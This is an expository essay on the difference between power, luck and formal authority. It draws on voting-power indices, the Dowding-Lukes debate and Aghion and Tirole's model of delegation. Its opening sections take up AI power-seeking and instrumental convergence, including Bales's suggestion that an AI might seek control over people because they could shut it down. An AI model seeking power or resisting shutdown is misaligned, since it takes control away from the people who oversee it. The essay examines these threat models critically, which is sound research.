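# Does achieving one's goals require power, and will AI agents seek it?

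## What are goals, power and formal authority?

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition. People often confuse it with getting what one wants or holding an office, as when they assume that a president is powerful and therefore gets their way. Political theorists have spent decades distinguishing these ideas, and economists have done similar work on firms and other organisations. Since the late 2000s, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also asked whether machines that pursue goals would have reason to acquire power.

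In the spring of 2013, Mervyn King had a goal and formal authority, but not enough power to achieve the goal. He was governor of the Bank of England and chaired the nine-member committee that sets British monetary policy. He wanted the Bank to buy more assets with newly created money, a policy called quantitative easing. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) show that in May he put to the vote a proposition to keep the stock of purchases at £375 billion. Six members voted for it, and King voted against it. He lost again in June, at his last meeting, by six votes to three. According to AFP's *Bank of England chief out voted in swan song meeting*, it was his fifth defeat in five months.

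Suppose an economist on the Bank's staff has no vote, but every month she recommends the policy she wants and the majority adopts it.

The economist has success, meaning that the outcome matches what the agent wanted, whatever caused it. King had no success on asset purchases, but he had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, which can take the form of an office, a vote or a management position. It is harder to tell whether the economist has power, because that depends on what the majority would have done without her memo. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund's *power and luck* (2012) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's account of power as the ability to shift outcomes towards what one desires. If her memo changed members' minds, she shifted the outcome. If they had already made up their minds, she got what she wanted without affecting the outcome, which Barry calls luck.

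King was also lucky in this way at the same May meeting, when the committee voted unanimously to hold Bank Rate, its main interest rate, at 0.5%. He got the result he voted for, but would have got it even if he had not voted. He was successful but not decisive. A decisive agent gets the outcome it wanted and would not have got it without its own action or vote. Each of the six members who beat him on asset purchases was also successful but not decisive. Five votes make a majority of nine, so the proposition would still have passed if any one of the six had changed sides, although the six together decided the result.

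### Goals and the agents that have them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. King presumably wanted asset purchases for the sake of the British economy, which would make the purchases an instrumental goal. The same object can be either kind of goal, as when one person wants money to pay the rent and another simply wants to be rich.

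An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most agents have several goals, and pursuing one may damage another.

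Preference satisfaction, or success, means that the world turns out the way an agent prefers, whether or not the agent feels satisfied. A person who wants her grandchildren to prosper gets what she wanted if they do, even if she never hears of it. Satisfaction comes in degrees, since an agent may get its second choice rather than its first.

Theorists represent such degrees with a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically according to an agent's final goals. Suppose a committee member assigns 1 to an expansion of asset purchases, 0.6 to no change and 0 to a cut. The order of the numbers gives her ranking, and the gaps between them matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose she can either accept no change for certain or force a new vote that is equally likely to produce an expansion or a cut. The new vote has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6,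 so she accepts no change if she maximises expected utility.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents as maximising expected utility and grants that this is a substantive assumption. It concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are. An agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to fill the world with paperclips can both maximise expected utility.

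Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out in *Robustness and Resource Control* that nearly any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a falling stone fits a function that assigns 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. They therefore require an agent with goals to plan, understand how its choices affect the world, keep fairly steady desires over time, and vary its means while its end stays fixed. Unlike the stone, a traveller who switches to the train when the bus breaks down meets this standard.

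Being directed at a goal is also different from being good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

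If random choices would score 10 on some task, and an agent could score 20 by using everything it can do, then an actual score of 15 gives a goal-directedness of 0.5. An agent with little ability still gets 1 if it does its best. The language models tested in early 2025 mostly scored below 1. Most could estimate the height of a toy block well when this was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower.

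Not everyone accepts that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be detected. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to find goals in a system's behaviour and in its internal states, and they see difficulties with both. It is therefore safer to treat "goal-directed agent" as a claim about how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal, which leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles human wanting.

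### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about. Thomas Hobbes used this sense in the seventeenth century when he described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good. "Power over" is the ability to get other people to act as one wishes. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard definition in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the long argument that followed, in which even Dahl's sharpest critics seemed to accept that power is something people exercise over others.

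Theorists disagree about how power over people relates to power to do things. The political scientist Keith Dowding told *New Philosopher* magazine that the first is a subset of the second, because one way to get something is to have others do it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, agrees, and argues that a power over someone which is not a power to do, obtain or hinder anything is no power at all. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two phrases express different concepts and should not be merged. The subset view is more practical for studying who gets what they want, because we can ask what an agent can do after gaining power, and then separately ask whether anyone else can now do less.

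In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves their careers, so it would be odd to say that they have lost power. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over people. More than one person's power to do things can also grow at the same time. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too.

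Power of either kind is an ability, and an agent can have an ability without using it. An employer who may dismiss her staff has power over them even in years when she dismisses nobody. Peter Morriss called the habit of seeing power only where someone visibly uses it the "exercise fallacy". Parietti explains that the problem arose because Dahl's definition let observers identify power only in open contests, while a dominant group may prevent a contest by keeping a proposal off the agenda. King's vote was also an unused ability. It would have settled the question of asset purchases if the other eight members had split four to four, but they did not do so that spring.

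Parietti also argues that all definitions of this kind are circular, because they say that someone has power if he can do such and such, and "can" already means "has the power to". The objection is fair, but it matters more for a theory of what power ultimately is than for the modest aim of using the word in one sense at a time. Dowding is content to do without a general definition, saying that scientists did not define energy and then go looking for it.

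### Office

Formal authority depends on recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) retells an example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer that illustrates this. The chair of a board proposes a date for a meeting, nobody objects, and the date is set. Then a window washer makes the same proposal. Again nobody objects, but the date is not set, because the window washer has no standing to propose dates to the board.

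Philosophers call authority practical when the holder's directives give others a reason to act. On the common view, that reason comes from the source of the directive, whatever its content. If the proper body sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers ought to obey it, just as they ought to have obeyed a limit of 60 if the body had chosen that. A doctor's diagnosis instead gives the patient a reason to believe something, so philosophers call the doctor's authority theoretical. The Bank's imaginary economist has at most theoretical authority.

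Practical authority has limits. A manager's right to assign tasks at work may not extend to tasks that are dangerous or immoral. King's office gave him the right to put propositions to the committee and to vote, but the right to set policy belonged to the committee as a whole. Having the right to decide also doesn't guarantee control of the decision. Economists call effective control "real authority", whoever has the right to decide.

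Holding office is one of several sources of power. Dowding also lists information, threats and offers, reputation, and changes to everybody's incentives, such as a tax on salt in food. Reputation can give power to someone who holds no office. For example, a child who never gives way to a bully may eventually stop the bullying by sheer stubbornness.

### Two questions, and a word that shifts

King's defeats show that a high office is not enough for an agent to get what it wants, and the economist without a vote suggests that office is not required either. It is less obvious whether an agent can also do without power, since an agent that relies on luck may not keep succeeding. To find out, we can start with what the agent wants and ask how the outcome came about.

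The other question is whether an agent whose goals are unknown has reason to acquire power. Someone who knows only that a machine will pursue some goal competently might still predict that it will seek whatever is useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

Levinstein and Rushing distinguish between kinds of power in a way that shows why the two questions may have different answers. An agent has "goal robust" power when it is well placed to reach one particular goal whatever happens, like a traveller who carries taxi fare in case the bus breaks down. It has "goal agnostic" power when an observer who doesn't know its goal would judge it well placed to reach a wide range of goals. "Resource control" power is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions, and they rank the president of the United States first in the world on this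 measure. Yet being president would not help someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. A great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might well refuse to spend much of her life getting rich, because she wants that time for mathematics.

An argument that slides from one meaning of "power" to another can look sound and prove nothing. Bales examines a simple one:

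1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, plausibly including humans, will lose power.

The opening premise is believable for power over people, or at least for domination, since domination requires a victim. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with many different goals, and the kind of power that does this is power to do things. So the premises are that power over others comes at their expense and that AI systems will gain power to do things. The conclusion does not follow from these premises. The cancer researcher is a counterexample, because she gains power to do things without anyone else losing any.

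Bales concludes that the worry needs another premise, either that AI systems would come to dominate people or that their growing abilities would reduce what people can do. He suggests that an AI system might seek control over people because their labour is useful to it, or because they could otherwise shut it down. These are claims about particular agents in particular circumstances, so they need support beyond the meaning of the word "power". Levinstein and Rushing make a similar distinction between their own categories. They think an advanced AI system with a goal would predictably try to set itself up for success, but find it much less clear that it would try to take control of the resources people depend on.

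## Can someone get what they want without power?

Someone without power can still get what they want if the people with power want the same thing. The imaginary economist at the Bank of England got what she wanted this way if the majority had made up its mind before reading her memo. Brian Barry analysed such cases in a 1980 article, *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, and theorists still argue over his definitions.

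Barry treats luck and decisiveness as probabilities, as *power and luck* explains. Your luck is how likely you are to get your way if you make no effort, and your decisiveness is how much an effort would add to that likelihood. Together they make up the overall chance of success:

success = decisiveness + luck

Suppose a town council has a 70% chance of building the playground Maria wants if she does nothing, and an 80% chance if she campaigns for it. If she campaigns, her success is 0.8, of which 0.7 is luck and 0.1 is decisiveness. She will probably get the playground, even though her campaigning adds little to the chance that it is built.

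In Barry's sense, power is the ability to shift outcomes, and it grows with the amount of opposition a person can overcome. A developer who could win over even a hostile council therefore has more power than Maria. But in a year when every councillor already wants what he wants, he is not decisive, because he would have got it anyway. Whether someone is decisive thus depends on what other people happen to want, but how much power they have does not. Likewise, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

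People can get what they want through luck, whether or not they try. In *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, Van den Brink and Steffen (2012) imagine a woman who wants to be rich and is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond into her lap. They call this brute good luck. They say a voter has action luck if she backs the winning side but her vote makes no difference. They complain that voting theorists credit Barry with the idea of action luck, although he was writing about people who get what they want without acting. They are right about the history, but the voter and the woman on the beach both succeed without being decisive.

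### What a vote adds

These probabilities are easy to calculate for voting, because the rules determine exactly when one person's vote matters. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) argue in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* that the calculation requires both the voting rule and how people tend to vote.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla form a committee that decides by majority. Ann always votes for what she wants. Ben and Carla vote independently of each other, and each agrees with Ann some fixed share of the time.

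| Ben and Carla | Result for Ann | Each agrees 50% of the time | Each agrees 90% of the time | Each agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with Ann | She wins, but would have won anyway (luck) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| One agrees with Ann | She wins because of her vote (decisiveness) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neither agrees with Ann | She loses | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| | Ann's success | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

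If each of Ann's two colleagues agrees with her 90% of the time, both agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and exactly one agrees with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Ann then gets what she wants 99% of the time, although her vote changes the result only 18% of the time. If her colleagues voted at random, her vote would change the result much more often, but she would get what she wants less often.

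Dan has no vote at all. He lives under a dictator who agrees with him 90% of the time and whom he cannot influence. His success is 0.9 and his decisiveness is 0, so all of his success is luck. He still gets what he wants more often than Ann does with her coin-tossing colleagues. (If Dan could change the dictator's mind by telling him something he didn't know, he would have some power after all.)

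Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, give formulas that cover any yes-or-no voting rule and any tendency to agree. Let S be the set of people who vote yes, and let p(S) be the probability that exactly those people do so. Voter i's success is the sum of p(S) over two kinds of vote pattern: those in which i votes yes and the proposal passes, and those in which i votes no and it fails. In symbols, with W as the collection of patterns that pass the proposal:

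success of i = Σ p(S) for i ∈ S ∈ W + Σ p(S) for i ∉ S ∉ W

The decisiveness of i is the total probability of the patterns in this sum where the result would change if i alone switched sides. The luck of i is the total probability of the remaining patterns in the sum. These two probabilities add up to the whole sum, so Barry's equation holds for every voting rule and every set of probabilities.

### Two indices that look like one

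Researchers who compare voting rules often don't know how people will vote, or don't want their assessment of a rule to depend on it. They therefore treat all 2ⁿ possible vote patterns among n voters as equally likely. Under this assumption, a voter's chance of success is her Rae index, named after the political scientist Douglas Rae, who proposed it in 1969 for rules that treat all voters alike. Her chance of being decisive is her Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose had anticipated it in 1946.

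Ann's committee has eight possible patterns. She is on the winning side in six of them and decisive in four, so her Rae index is 0.75 and her Banzhaf index is 0.5. These numbers fit an identity that Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley established in 1979 for all such rules:

2 × Rae = 1 + Banzhaf

Here twice the success (2 × 0.75) equals one plus the decisiveness (1 + 0.5). Dubey and Shapley concluded that the Rae index was "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise", and as late as 2004 Madeleine Hosli and Moshé Machover called the two concepts "virtually identical". If that were true in general, a person with no decisiveness would have a success of exactly 0.5, and so would get what they want no more often than by a coin toss.

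But Dan has a success of 0.9 and no decisiveness, so the identity 2 × success = 1 + decisiveness fails for him. It also fails for Ann when her colleagues agree with her 90% of the time, because her success is then 0.99 and her decisiveness 0.18, which makes the left side 1.98 and the right side 1.18. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano prove that the identity holds for every voting rule only if all vote patterns are equally likely.

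The proof is short if people vote independently, as Freixas and Pons show in *Similarities and differences between Success and Decisiveness*. Suppose Ann votes yes with probability q. Let A be the chance that the proposal passes if she votes yes, and B the chance that it passes if she votes no. Then:

decisiveness = A − B

success = qA + (1 − q)(1 − B)

If q is one half, success is ½ + ½(A − B), which is the identity. To see that nothing else will do, put both formulas into the identity and simplify. The result is:

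(2q − 1)(A + B − 1) = 0

This must be true for every voting rule, including unanimity. Under unanimity, B is 0 because Ann's no vote defeats the proposal, and A is less than 1 because someone else may vote no. The second bracket is therefore not zero, so the first must be, which means q is one half. The same argument applies to Ben and Carla. If everyone independently votes yes half the time, all voting patterns are equally likely.

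People who share opinions do not vote independently, so the general proof instead compares the unanimity rule with a rule that ignores Ann and passes a proposal whenever all the others vote yes. Let a be the probability that everyone votes yes, b the probability that everyone except Ann does, and c the probability that Ann votes no.

Under unanimity, Ann's success is a + c and her decisiveness is a + b. Under the rule that ignores her, her success is a + c − b and her decisiveness is 0. If the identity holds for both rules, then 2(a + c) = 1 + a + b and 2(a + c − b) = 1. Subtracting gives a = b, so a unanimous yes must be as likely as a vote in which only Ann says no. Repeating the comparison with one fewer yes vote each time shows that every pattern must have the same probability.

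In real committees, some combinations of votes are much more likely than others. If Ann votes yes half the time and her two colleagues each independently agree with her 90% of the time, a unanimous yes has a probability of 0.405, and a vote in which she alone says no has a probability of 0.005. Equal likelihood may still be a sensible assumption for someone designing a constitution, who should not favour voters for having popular opinions, but it is a poor guide to how often a particular person will get what she wants.

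Success also depends on whether a person wants change. Suppose a proposal needs the unanimous support of three people, and all combinations of votes are equally likely. Someone who votes yes succeeds only if the other two also vote yes, which has probability 0.25, while someone who votes no always succeeds. Yet both are decisive with probability 0.25, because either vote changes the outcome only if the other two vote yes. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano argue that this matters for the European Union's Council of Ministers, where governments worry particularly about having proposals imposed on them.

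An organisation can give its members the same kind of luck without consulting them. Van den Brink and Steffen describe a hierarchy in which a proposal goes from a junior member to a middle one and then to the top manager, and any of them can reject it. If each person is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, three quarters of proposals are rejected before they reach the top manager. She would have opposed half of those, so 37.5% of the time she gets what she wants without acting. The other 25% of proposals reach her, and she decides them as she likes. Her rate of success is therefore 62.5%, and most of it comes from decisions in which she took no part.

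### Why the same people keep winning

These calculations treat other people's agreement with Dan or Ann as given. Some groups enjoy such agreement for decades, and Keith Dowding called this "systematic luck". A group is systematically lucky if, because of how its society is structured, it gets what it wants without having to act. Dowding accepted that the phrase sounds odd. By "luck" he meant something closer to fortune than to chance, which comes with certain positions in society, whoever occupies them.

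His main example is capitalists. Politicians in a competitive democracy face an election every few years, and the disruption of moving to a socialist economy would come long before any benefits. So no government tries it, and capitalists keep their system without having to defend it. Property developers are another example. They often get their way in city politics because most residents also want growth, or at least don't object to it.

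Dowding criticised what he called the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. Often the obstacle is a collective action problem, in which people share an interest but each has reason not to act on it. In Gary, Indiana, where US Steel polluted the air, residents might all have preferred clean air but feared losing jobs if their town alone adopted strict rules. National rules would have removed that fear, but far more people would have had to organise to get them. US Steel benefited from this difficulty whether or not it had helped create it.

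Lukes and Haglund think "luck" is the wrong word for advantages like these. Winning a lottery once is lucky, but if outcomes match a group's interests year after year, they argue, something must keep producing the match, probably unequal power that reproduces itself. They point out that Scandinavian countries with a social democratic history distribute income and welfare quite differently from other capitalist countries. Political choices therefore affect how much power capitalists have, and calling the result luck hides those choices. Timcke (2024), in *A Social Analysis of Institutional Luck*, goes further and argues that talk of individual bad luck allows institutions to back out of their welfare commitments.

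Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using power. Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. Lukes and Haglund think the use of power need not be deliberate, since investors who move their money can put people out of work without knowing that those people exist. They also think power can be used by doing nothing, as when the United States under George W. Bush refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Finally, they argue that powerful people help to create the collective action problems from which they benefit. For example, American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law gives them only weak protection against dismissal, and in the American South racism kept striking white miners from joining forces with black miners.

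Their most awkward point for Barry's equation is that other people's power can shape what a person wants. Success is how closely the outcome matches those wants. John Gaventa studied miners in the Appalachian mountains who fought the mine owners and eventually stopped fighting. If such miners come to want no more than the owners offer, their success rises although nothing in their lives has improved. People can also lower their hopes on their own, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. High success is therefore weak evidence that someone is doing well, unless we also know how they came to want what they got.

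Dowding has not given up the idea. Dowding (2003) had already defended it against Barry, who disliked this use of his own concept, by arguing that it produces fewer anomalies and serves empirical research better. The argument with Lukes resumed in 2021, after a new edition of Dowding's book *Rational Choice and Political Power*. Lukes wrote that where Dowding uses luck to explain why dominated people acquiesce, the explanation is more likely to be power, which can be most effective when it is hardest to observe. Dowding's reply to his commentators again traces powerlessness to collective action problems, and its title, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), suggests how the two views might fit together. A single firm among thousands cannot change a government's tax policy by leaving the country, so it is lucky that the government fears an exodus. All the firms could leave together,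 so they have power as a group. The six committee members who outvoted Mervyn King were likewise individually lucky and collectively powerful.

Dowding also offers a test: when someone challenges a group's interests, the group will respond if it is powerful and will be unable to if it is only lucky. The test is good in principle, but the challenge may never come. We can also ask what would happen if the group wanted something different. If investors stopped minding high taxes, governments would have less reason to keep taxes low. Policy therefore depends on what investors want, which looks like power even if no investor ever lobbies anyone, and Lukes and Haglund are more persuasive on this example. But if the developers in a city whose residents favor growth lost interest in it, the residents would still want it, so those developers are lucky, as Dowding says.

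Researchers can sometimes use data to separate power from luck. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, measured how close European Union laws came to what the European Parliament wanted. They then used models of the legislative process to ask whether the match came from the Parliament's own power or from luck, meaning that other institutions held similar positions. They found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires its agreement, and that luck accounted for some of its other successes.

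### Ordinary Americans and richer Americans

In the best-known study of this kind, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as a stand-in for the economic elite. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

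On their own, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well, with an estimated effect of 0.64. But middle-income and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things, and the correlation between their views was 0.78. When Gilens and Page put both groups and the interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect of affluent opinion was 0.76, and that of interest groups was 0.56. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but only because richer citizens want them too, which would put the average American in much the same position as Dan.

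Several political scientists disputed the result. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the model was likely to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. When two groups agree so often, few cases show which of them policy follows. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups had disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income citizens 47%.

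Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the two groups differ in how much they support a policy, they tend to rank policies in the same order. Policy therefore ends up about where it would be if politicians listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied the same year in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, objecting that citizens who are represented by coincidence still lack influence of their own.

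The critics have weakened the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence at all. But the near-even split in the 185 disputed cases does not show that they have much, because counting wins measures success rather than influence. The split could arise because both groups have some influence, or because neither has much and something else usually decides the outcome, such as the difficulty of changing any law. The original model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. Gilens and Page also found that changes supported by 80% of the public went through only about 43% of the time. As under the unanimity rule, people who wanted no change had the easier task. Both sides accept that middle-income Americans often get what they want and that affluent Americans usually want it too. It is much less certain how often middle-income Americans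 would get what they want if the two groups really disagreed.

### If other people change their minds

Dan's success of 0.9 depends on the dictator's opinions. If the dictator comes to disagree with him 90% of the time, Dan's success falls to 0.1, and he can do nothing about it. Lukes and Haglund mention the Taliban, who were lucky until their interests were no longer consistent enough with those of the United States.

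A little power may not protect someone much when others change their minds. If Ben and Carla each come to agree with Ann only 10% of the time, her success falls from 0.99 to 0.19. She loses 0.8, the same as Dan. Her decisiveness stays at 0.18, because Ben and Carla are as likely to split as they were before. Only the dictator, who can overcome any opposition, is unaffected when others change their minds.

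The problem gets worse over time for anyone whose goal needs continuing support. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the dictator turns against a project Dan cares about and ends it for good. The project has a 95% chance of lasting a year, but only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty. An agent that is content to rely on other people's cooperation therefore has to consider how long that cooperation will last.

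Some luck is more reliable than Dan's, which depends on one man's opinions. A pedestrian who wants cars to keep to one side of the road gets her wish every day without any power over drivers. She can count on getting it tomorrow too, because every driver has his own reasons for keeping to that side, and millions of them would have to change their minds together for her to be disappointed.

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around people in Dan's position. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave may do whatever he likes, but Pettit denies that he is free, because the master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this condition domination, and it exists even if the master never interferes. A slave who gets his way by cunning or flattery is no freer, since he still needs the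 master's goodwill.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who think of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that their view can explain what is wrong here. They say that if the master is very unlikely to interfere, the slave has a good deal of freedom, but he usually can't combine certain actions. He can go to the market, and he can insult his master, but he may not be able to insult his master and then go to the market.

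Pettit and his critics disagree about whether a remote possibility of interference makes a person unfree. Whether the slave will get what he wants depends more on how likely interference is, and with a steady enough master his chances may be excellent. But he has to work to keep them that way, by watching the master's moods and not wanting anything that would annoy him. When the master dies, the slave will belong to an heir he did not choose.

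## Does whoever holds formal authority decide what happens?

Many employees also depend on someone who could overrule them at any time. But a boss may let a subordinate have his way because he knows more about the decision than she does, not out of kindness.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory on this idea in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. The president of a country likewise controls only a small share of the executive branch's decisions. In each case, one person or group has formal authority, while someone lower down has much of the real authority, or effective control.

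### A boss, a subordinate and a choice of projects

In the theory, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first. Each would affect the boss's profit and the subordinate's private benefits, such as perks, new skills or a chance to show his ability. Doing nothing gives both of them zero. For each person, at least one project is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing.

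The boss makes a profit B if they carry out her favourite project, and the subordinate gets a benefit b if they carry out his. On average, he gets βb from her favourite and she gets αB from his. Both α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1, and they measure how far the two people's interests agree. A value of 1 means that the other person's favourite is, on average, as good as one's own.

Events then take place in this order:

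1. The boss decides which of them will have formal authority over the choice.
2. Each investigates the projects privately. The boss learns all the payoffs with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and otherwise they learn nothing. More effort raises the probability, at an increasing cost.
3. The person without formal authority can tell the other what he or she has learned.
4. The person with formal authority picks a project, or none.

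Nobody can describe the projects in advance, so a contract can specify who will choose a project but not which one. The subordinate earns a fixed wage, so he has no share in the profit.

Suppose the boss has formal authority. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite. She may suspect that another project would suit her better, but she doesn't know which one, and a blind guess could be disastrous. His proposal is worth αB to her on average, which is better than doing nothing, so she accepts it. He then has real authority without formal authority. If neither has learned the payoffs, they do nothing.

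If the subordinate has formal authority, the roles are reversed. When he knows the payoffs he picks his favourite, and the boss cannot stop him. When only she knows them, he accepts her suggestion. Adding up these cases gives each person's expected payoff:

| Who has formal authority | Boss's payoff | Subordinate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb |
| Subordinate | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb |

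Each person must also subtract the disutility of their own effort, which Aghion and Tirole write as g_P(E) for the boss and g_A(e) for the subordinate.

Now suppose the boss learns the payoffs with probability 0.2 and the subordinate with probability 0.8, and her favourite project gives him half of what his own would (β = 0.5). If we hold their efforts fixed, leave out the costs and count his best payoff as 1, he can expect the following:

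| Who knows the payoffs | Probability | His payoff if the boss has formal authority | His payoff if he has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the subordinate | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the boss | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | | 0.74 | 0.82 |

When the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's proposal determines the outcome 64% of the time, and her own judgement determines it 20% of the time. The subordinate gets 74% of his best payoff without the right to decide, and having that right would add only 8 percentage points.

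In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and each person gains only from the one they favour. β is then the chance that both favour the same project, and each person's expected payoff is their chance of success. If the subordinate made no effort, he would still succeed 10% of the time, when the boss knows the payoffs and favours the same project. In Barry's terms, this is a luck of 0.1, and it is the same whoever has formal authority. The subordinate's decisiveness is 0.64 without formal authority and 0.72 with it.

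### When the office matters

Formal authority changes the result only when both people know the payoffs. If just one of them does, that person's favourite goes ahead whoever has the right to choose. With efforts fixed, formal authority is therefore worth this much to the subordinate:

E × e × (1 − β) × b

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the boss learned the payoffs 80% of the time instead of 20%, the subordinate would expect 0.56 without formal authority and 0.88 with it. If their interests also diverged more, so that her preferred option gave him only a tenth of his best payoff, he would expect 0.24 without it and about 0.82 with it. Formal authority adds most to a subordinate's success when he and the boss both know what they want and they want different things.

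The boss's loss from giving up formal authority is E × e × (1 − α) × B. Since E and e appear in both expressions, a boss who wants to make a job attractive can ignore them and compare B(1 − α) with b(1 − β). She should give away decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the employee, such as his clothes or haircut. Aghion and Tirole think companies roughly follow this rule. Head offices often leave purchasing, manufacturing and short-term investment to division managers, but traditionally keep control of advertising and bargaining with unions, where a division's choice can hurt the rest of the firm.

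An ignorant boss has no real authority in this model because the subordinate's favourite project is always worth something to her on average. If it were instead equally likely to earn her 10 or lose her 12, she would expect to lose 1 by accepting it, so she would refuse. Her right to refuse would then matter a great deal, even though she knew nothing about the project itself. Aghion and Tirole mention a milder case, where only one of the serious projects would lose her money. If the subordinate can prove which one it is, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled it out. A subordinate's real authority therefore requires some trust from his boss as well as superior knowledge.

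### How office changes effort

The two people's efforts would in fact change if formal authority changed hands. When the boss has it, what the subordinate learns is useful to him only if she has learned nothing, which happens 80% of the time in the example. Learning therefore gains him (1 − E)b on average, or 0.8 of his best payoff. When he has formal authority, he always gets b if he learns and an average of Eβb if he doesn't. Learning then gains him (1 − βE)b, or 0.9 of his best payoff, so he has reason to investigate harder.

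Once the boss gives up formal authority, she has less reason to investigate, because the subordinate will ignore her whenever he knows the payoffs himself. If his favourite option gives her half of her best payoff, B, and he has an 80% chance of learning the payoffs, her gain from learning them falls from (1 − αe)B, or 0.6B, to (1 − e)B, or 0.2B. Each person increases their effort until the benefit of a little more no longer outweighs the burden. Aghion and Tirole prove that, under their assumptions, delegation raises the subordinate's effort and lowers the boss's.

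The change can be large. Suppose each person's favourite project is worth 0.8 to them, and learning the payoffs with probability E costs ½E², the cost function that Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2014), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, use to explain the model. Suppose also that α and β are equal. Solving the conditions for both people's efforts gives these results, with the cost of effort subtracted from the payoffs:

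| α and β | Who has formal authority | Boss knows | Subordinate knows | Boss's payoff | Subordinate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Boss | 71% | 24% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Subordinate | 24% | 71% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | Boss | 64% | 29% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | Subordinate | 29% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

When α and β are 0.5, each person would rather have formal authority. When they are 0.7, each would rather the other had it, because the other then does most of the investigating and chooses something nearly as good. The subordinate would get his favourite project more often with formal authority, but the extra work would cost him more than this is worth. (The calculation leaves out any pleasure in being in charge, which experimenters have studied separately.)

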